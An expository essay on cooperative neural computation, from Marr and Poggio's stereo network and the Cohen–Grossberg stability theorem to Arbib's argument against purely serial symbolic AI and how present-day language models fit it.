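Marr and Poggio's network differs from Dev's mainly in its inhibition. Henkel (1997) explains in *Classical Cooperative Schemes* that Dev's inhibitory links join different depths at one horizontal position, whereas Marr and Poggio's run along each eye's line of sight. In the patch, matching left dot 2 to right dot 2 uses a right-hand dot that the correct match for left dot 1 also needs. Marr and Poggio's inhibition makes these two matches compete, but inhibition based only on position in the left image does not.

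Marr and Poggio wrote that Dev had not worked out what the network was supposed to compute, and that the resulting inhibition "apparently fails to provide a satisfactory algorithm". Their reasoning about the geometry is sound, but they offered no simulation of Dev's network to support the verdict. Their stronger point is that the modeller must state the problem before designing the network, because a modeller who has used Amari's mathematics to find the stable patterns still needs an argument about surfaces and lines of sight to work out which patterns are correct.

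### Where smoothness fails

The continuity rule is wrong at the borders of objects, where depth jumps. Marr and Poggio accepted this because borders take up only a small part of most images. The errors mainly affect small and thin objects. In the patch, the same two rows of dots would appear if left dot 4 matched right dot 6 and left dot 5 matched right dot 5, which would put these two dots at different depths from each other and from the rest. This solution also uses every dot once, but the network would still produce a flat surface because it favours the matches that neighbouring cells support. In Marr and Poggio's simulations, the smallest area that the network could resolve grew with the area's disparity.

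The uniqueness constraint also has exceptions. Someone looking at a goldfish through the side of its bowl sees glass and fish in the same direction. Marr and Poggio dealt with this by matching sharp changes in brightness, each of which usually comes from only one of the two. In 1985, Prazdny objected that inhibition between depths would make it impossible to see transparent surfaces, and proposed a network with only excitation. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* treats this as a trade-off between a constraint's effectiveness and its flexibility, with a balance that may differ between species and situations.

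The strongest criticism came three years later from Marr and Poggio themselves. In *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (1979), they wrote that nobody had shown any of the cooperative models, including their own and Dev's, to work on natural images. The models also fitted human vision poorly. Some people can still fuse a stereogram when one image is 15% larger than the other, which makes disparity change steadily across the picture instead of staying equal between neighbours. People also tolerate severe blurring of one image, and they seem to rely on eye movements, which the models do not need.

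Their new theory avoids most false matches instead of suppressing them. It first compares heavily blurred versions of the two images, which have few features that could be mismatched. The rough result steers the eyes until the images nearly line up, so finer detail has to be matched only over a small range.

Experiments had found hysteresis in human stereo vision, and cooperative networks naturally produce hysteresis. Marr and Poggio suggested that it could come instead from a memory that stores the depth map after matching. Hysteresis in perception is therefore weak evidence for a cooperative network, though Marr and Poggio conceded that the matching might still be cooperative.

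### Does the network always settle?

Amari's analysis describes how a single active region behaves and what happens near particular equilibria. It does not establish how a field behaves from an arbitrary starting state, with scattered activity and uneven input. Marr and Poggio proved that their algorithm converges for random-dot stereograms under a wide range of settings, but remarked that general results seemed hard to obtain.

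Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg published one in 1983. Grossberg (1988), in *Content-Addressable Memory Storage By Neural Networks*, contrasts such global results with the local analysis that Amari and Arbib had surveyed. The theorem covers networks of the form

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)]

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i, aᵢ scales how fast it changes, bᵢ contains its own decay and steady input, and cᵢⱼ is the inhibition from unit j, with negative values for excitation. The proof has three main conditions, along with some mild technical ones:

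- the connections are symmetric, so cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ;
- aᵢ is never negative;
- a unit's output fⱼ never falls as its activity rises.

Cohen and Grossberg then constructed a single quantity, V, from the state of the whole network:

V = −Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(x) fᵢ′(x) dx + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ fⱼ fₖ

where each integral runs from 0 to xᵢ. Differentiating and using the symmetry gives

dV/dt = −Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ′ (bᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fⱼ)²

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so V can never increase. Like a marble rolling down the side of a bowl, the network moves to lower V until it reaches an equilibrium, of which there may be many.

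Amari's field has symmetric connections, because w is the same in both directions. The theorem applies if a long row of units stands in for the continuous line and their output rises smoothly, so with steady input the network will settle from any starting state. The theorem does not give widths, speeds or thresholds, or establish whether the state reached is a correct reading of the images. Answering those questions still requires Amari's local analysis and Marr and Poggio's argument about surfaces.

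The symmetry condition excludes many networks, including Amari and Arbib's winner-take-all network, where the connections to and from the inhibitory unit have opposite signs. The same is true whenever separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons act on each other, as they do throughout the brain. Grossberg shows that a change of variables can make some asymmetric networks symmetric, but not all of them.

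Amari's own paper shows that the guarantee of stability applies only to the simplified single layer. When he split the field into an excitatory and an inhibitory layer, it could oscillate for ever if the inhibition was stronger than the excitation within the excitatory layer. With one set of parameters, it also carried a travelling wave 7.6 units wide that moved 7.3 units per time constant. A modeller who treats the inhibitory cells as a separate layer therefore has to prove stability again.

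### A local excitation in the fly's brain

The clearest biological counterpart to Amari's local excitation is in the fruit fly. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in place under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball surrounded by a visual display. They recorded from neurons arranged around the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. As the fly turned, a patch of activity moved round the ring like a compass needle. The patch followed landmarks when there were any. In the dark, it followed the fly's own turning and remained when the fly stood still.

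That observation alone could not show that the ring sustains the patch, since a steady signal from elsewhere might have held it in place. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). They used light to activate neurons at a place they chose on the ring, in flies flying with their heads fixed. The artificial patch replaced the existing one, and the circuit maintained and moved it much as it would a natural patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that the ring combines local excitation with inhibition that reaches all the way round.

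This matches Amari's field in the most important respects, since the patch outlasts its stimulus and can rest at any of many positions. The long reach of the inhibition explains why the new patch abolished the old one, whereas two distant excitations could coexist in the worked example. A compass has to indicate a single direction, and it also needs signals about turning to push the patch round the ring. The symmetric connections of Amari's single layer do not supply those signals.

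## Arbib's case that serial, symbolic AI was not enough

AI researchers in the 1970s wanted to write programs that could do things far beyond the abilities of a frog or a fly, such as understanding speech and describing photographs. Most of them worked in symbolic AI, where a program stores knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules, usually one step at a time. According to the historian Tara Abraham, this approach rested on the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, so a digital computer can in principle imitate intelligent behaviour.

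Arbib doubted that this was enough. He presented part of his argument in January 1975, at a New York symposium on parallel processing in AI, and developed it in papers over the next two years. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains compute with many parts active at once.
2. AI researchers write serial programs because they have serial computers, so a serial program for a task does not show that the task is serial.
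3. The way a system organises its computation affects what it can do in the time available.
4. A theory of intelligence therefore needs cooperative computation.

### Adding numbers and walking through doors

Arbib used addition to illustrate the point about serial programs. Adding two long numbers seems to require working from right to left, because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. In 4,758 + 3,246, the units column produces a carry into the tens, the tens into the hundreds, and the hundreds into the thousands. Adding two n-digit numbers this way takes time proportional to n.

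A look-ahead adder avoids most of the waiting. It first determines, for all columns at once, how each column's two digits would affect a carry.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Sends a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4 + 3 = 7 | Never |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 = 9 | Only if it receives one |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | Only if it receives one |
| Units | 8 + 6 = 14 | Always |

Neighbouring columns then combine their results. Together, the units and tens always send a carry, and the hundreds pass it on, so the thousands digit is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and the answer is 8,004. Each round of combining doubles the number of columns each result covers, so the time grows only with the logarithm of n. For numbers with 1,024 digits, ten rounds replace a chain of up to 1,023 carries.

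Shmuel Winograd had shown in 1965 that no adder can do fundamentally better. The first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers, and components that each take only a few inputs need about log n stages to combine them all.

The example supports the second premise well, but it shows parallel computation, not cooperative computation. The adder's designer decides in advance which columns combine at which stage. The columns do not compete, and the adder does not settle into an equilibrium. Someone could therefore accept everything Arbib wrote about carries and still think a program should control the computation.

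Arbib also conceded that the world imposes an order on some tasks. For example, you have to walk to a door before you can go through it. But he saw plenty of room for parallel work within that order. A person walking to a door keeps their balance, watches for obstacles and gets a hand ready for the handle at the same time. In his later theory, Arbib described such behaviour with "coordinated control programs". Barnden explains that these are partly like a flowchart, in which one schema activates the next, and partly like an engineer's diagram of a control system, in which schemas running together exchange signals continuously.

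The strongest support for the premise about time is the slowness of neurons. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people do complex things in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, while AI programs of the day needed millions.

However, the time saved by parallel hardware depends on the task. Kibler and Conery (1985), in *Parallelism in AI Programs*, disputed a "folk theorem" that parallelism would never speed up AI programs more than about tenfold. They described two representative algorithms that a reasonable number of processors could speed up a hundredfold. But engineers who built parallel versions of expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, got only small gains because few rules applied at any moment and each involved little computation. Arbib's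 premise is therefore safer for vision, where the same work must be done all over an image, than for reasoning with rules.

### Hearsay-II and VISIONS

Arbib wanted AI to continue its work on representing knowledge. He wrote in his 1976 paper that cooperative computation and learning would augment that work, and he counted expert systems and language understanding among AI's successes. According to Barnden, he also saw schema theory as part of the same enterprise as frames and scripts, which symbolic AI used to describe familiar situations and sequences of events.

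Two of his main examples were symbolic systems. One was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. It kept rival interpretations of an utterance side by side in a shared data structure called the blackboard, whereas its predecessor had followed the most promising interpretation and backtracked if that failed. Independent modules, each with its own kind of knowledge about speech or language, posted hypotheses on the blackboard and revised existing ones. A likely word could support a hypothesis about a phrase, and a likely phrase could prompt a search for a missing word.

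*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) presented the system's design as a general way to coordinate independent processes so that they solve a problem cooperatively. In *Language and Brain* (2017), Arbib still cited Hearsay-II as an example of cooperative computation.

Hearsay-II is an imperfect example because it had a scheduler that ranked the waiting modules and chose which to run next, which is close to having a central controller. It was also less accurate than Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, which was the best performer in Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the US government's speech-understanding project. Harpy combined all its knowledge in one network of possible utterances and searched that network with a single uniform procedure.

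VISIONS, which Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman developed at Amherst, interpreted photographs of outdoor scenes. It is a better test of Arbib's argument because brains see well and quickly. Arbib used it to show how schema instances could interpret a picture by competing and cooperating, as in his example of the foliage and the ice cream.

This method avoids examining every possible interpretation of the whole picture. If a picture has ten regions and each could be any of eight things, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, ways to label it. But there are only 80 schema instances, and each interacts only with its rivals and neighbours. However, the system may settle on the wrong answer. An ice cream and a cone support each other just as foliage and a trunk do, so the picture has two consistent interpretations, and the one with an early advantage may win.

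In one street scene, VISIONS missed a mailbox. It also found a house but failed to realise that a patch of white, partly hidden by a tree, belonged to the same house's wall. Arbib discussed changes that would let it notice both. Barnden replied that he had looked closely at the same picture and also missed them until he read Arbib's discussion. On Arbib's theory, perception serves action, so someone with no letter to post has little reason to notice a mailbox.

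The instances in VISIONS excited and inhibited one another, but they also posted goals and hypotheses that the rest of the system could read, much as the modules of Hearsay-II did. Amari and Arbib's equations do not cover such messages. VISIONS therefore shows that cooperation and competition can organise a symbolic program, but it is not evidence that a network of simple units could do the same job.

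### Barnden's two difficulties

Barnden worried about the foliage example because a real blob could be a great many things. If each of the ten regions had a thousand candidates instead of eight, there would be 10,000 instances, with 499,500 pairs of rivals in every region. A shared inhibitory unit removes the need for direct links between rivals. Kriener and colleagues' modified network, in which weak candidates contribute no inhibition, can choose quickly among many options. This partly answers Barnden, but it does not show that many such choices, each affecting its neighbours, will settle on a sensible reading of a scene.

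Barnden also suggested that the image as a whole might first activate a schema for the type of scene, which would reduce the number of candidates for each part. A viewer who had already recognised a park would be unlikely to consider mashed potato. Arbib's theory could accommodate this, because schemas can activate other schemas, but the competition would then start with whole scenes.

The other difficulty is representing several instances of one schema at once. Arbib admitted that he had no neural mechanism for this. Barnden (1987), in *The centrality of instantiations*, explains why the problem is hard. If a network of neurons is the tree schema, those neurons' firing rates can represent one tree. With two trees in view, the same neurons would have to fire at two different rates at once. The brain might superimpose the two states, make temporary copies of the network, or store each tree's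 details elsewhere and let the network use them in turn. Each option raises questions, such as how the brain could set up a copy quickly enough and how it would release the neurons afterwards.

Barnden considered multiple instances of a schema to be the main substance of Arbib's general theory, because the idea that the brain consists of interacting processes was hardly new. Yet the issue does not arise in Arbib's most detailed models. His toad model, for example, has one permanent schema for detecting barriers and never needs a second copy of it.

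### Objections from symbolic AI

A more basic objection is that a serial computer can do anything a parallel one can. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle sets out the reasoning that excited early AI researchers. For any algorithm there is a Turing machine, an idealised serial computer, that can run it, and one universal Turing machine can simulate all the others. If the brain follows an algorithm, a serial machine can follow it too.

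Arbib could accept this, since his argument was about time and organisation, not about what is computable in principle. The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and a serial machine that handled a billion of them per second would need more than a day to update them all once. A simulated cooperative network is still cooperative, so simulating it is no argument against using Arbib's ideas to explain its behaviour.

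Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further in a lecture published in 1976, proposing that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The claim of sufficiency does little to weaken Arbib's case, because even if a symbolic program could be as intelligent as a person, the person's brain might work differently. Symbol manipulation also doesn't have to be serial, as the design of Hearsay-II shows.

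The claim of necessity is harder to reconcile with Arbib's view, because it implies that a generally intelligent brain must be a symbol system at some level of description, however its neurons work. A frog that picks a fly by competition among neurons is not a counterexample, because Newell and Simon meant intelligence of human scope. Anderson and Lebiere (2003), in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, discuss Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind. These included flexible behaviour, by which he meant the ability to compute anything computable, but he also required the system to work in real time and to be something a brain could implement.

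Arbib's view was closer to Newell and Simon's than the contrast between brains and symbols suggests. Barnden reports that Arbib thought high-level units such as rules could spare the brain a great deal of intensive parallel processing. Barnden found this balanced view appealing but wanted a better argument for it, because low-level parallel processing might not burden the rest of the system at all.

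In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the best-known objection to neural networks as theories of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange. A network of connected units does not have to work this way, because it could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no way to represent the reverse.

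Barnden had described a related problem a year earlier, in his commentary on Arbib. Suppose a network has to represent two facts at once, that John loves Mary and that Bill loves Sally. If it has one unit for each person and one for loving, all five are active. The same five would be active if John loved Sally and Bill loved Mary. Separate units for John as lover and Mary as loved do not help, because both situations have the same two lovers and the same two people being loved.

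A standard solution is to recruit a separate group of neurons for each fact, with one group linking John to Mary and another linking Bill to Sally. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to such solutions was that a network that builds structured thoughts is simply the hardware for a symbol system, and that the explanation lies in the symbols. This was a serious challenge to researchers who wanted networks to replace symbols, but less of one to Arbib, who had always wanted a level of description above the neurons. However, his schema instances would have to supply the structure, and he lacked a neural mechanism for that.

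Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI, took a middle position in *Logical vs. Analogical*, arguing for systems built from diverse components, some symbolic and some made of networks. Arbib's plans for future computers were broadly similar. *Schemas and neural networks for sixth generation computing* (1989) proposes machines made of many specialised devices, a large share of them arrays of neuron-like parts, with schemas as the programming language. Programmers would specify the tasks of small agents, which would then learn to do them.

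### Arbib and present-day AI

The leading AI systems are now neural networks that run on massively parallel hardware. Arbib was right to expect AI to turn to parallel computation and learning, but these systems only partly fit his idea of cooperative computation. In a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, signals pass through a fixed series of layers, and the units do not keep adjusting to one another until they reach an equilibrium. The model does involve some competition, because each position in the text divides a fixed total of attention among earlier positions. It produces its output serially, generating one word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and running again.

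In his 2025 article, Arbib wrote that large language models are "very different from biological brains". One difference is how they learn. Backpropagation, the usual training method, works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much to change each connection. Arbib calls it non-biological. In 1989, he had doubted that the learning methods then available could explain human learning as a whole, and he expected different domains to need different techniques.

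He also objects that a language model keeps the text so far but no working memory of what it plans to say. He allows that the model might recompute its plan for every word, and there is evidence that something like this happens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often activated possible rhymes before starting the line that would end with one. When they suppressed the planned word, the model usually wrote a different line, so a plan can guide many words even though the model outputs them one at a time.

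Arbib's main complaint is the neglect of action. In his account, brains evolved to help animals choose what to do next, and perception and memory serve that purpose. He found that the US National Institutes of Health's November 2024 workshop on AI and neuroscience almost completely ignored the control of movement. No speaker he discussed analysed what intelligence is. One approach he describes counts an animal as intelligent if it can survive and reproduce in a complex environment. That standard includes frogs but excludes language models, however well they reason. Arbib adds that much human intelligence belongs to groups and to the tools and documents they make. In his view, language models store a group's data but leave out detailed links that true understanding may require.

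The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko is more optimistic about the comparison. She told the workshop that language models are a new "model organism" for studying language, because their internal representations resemble those in human brains processing the same text. Arbib objects that a different process may produce a similar representation. The same difficulty arises with recordings from animals, where a winner-take-all model can fit the data even if the brain uses a different circuit.

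Mathematics is a harder case for Arbib, because formal proof was one of symbolic AI's core subjects. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

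This supports Arbib's belief that parallel networks are good for more than seeing and moving. It also weakens the structural objection. Replacing "every number has a larger one" with "one number is larger than every other" ruins a proof, and it is the same kind of mistake as reading "John loves Mary" as "Mary loves John". A network that helps to produce millions of correct lines must handle such structure reliably. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the network got this ability from training, and that they wanted a theory in which the mind's basic design guarantees it.

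Symbolic methods also contributed to the result. Every line of the proof is a string of symbols, and a conventional program checked it by applying explicit rules. Arbib wrote in 1989 that schemas choose a course of action by analogy, planning and interaction, which "need have little in common with formal deduction". Claude may have searched for the proof in a similar way, but mathematicians accept the proof because every step follows by formal deduction. A network proposed steps, a symbolic program checked them and a mathematician guided the approach. This arrangement is close to the mixture that Minsky recommended, and it resembles the partnership between people and machines that Arbib described in 1976 as a form of cooperative computation.

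Claude's success is weak evidence about brains, though, because Claude is a network trained by a non-biological method, and Arbib considers its style of output unlike human speech. Arbib's supporters cannot use that success to show that brains compute by competition and cooperation, just as Newell and Simon could not use a successful symbolic program to show that people think the way the program does.
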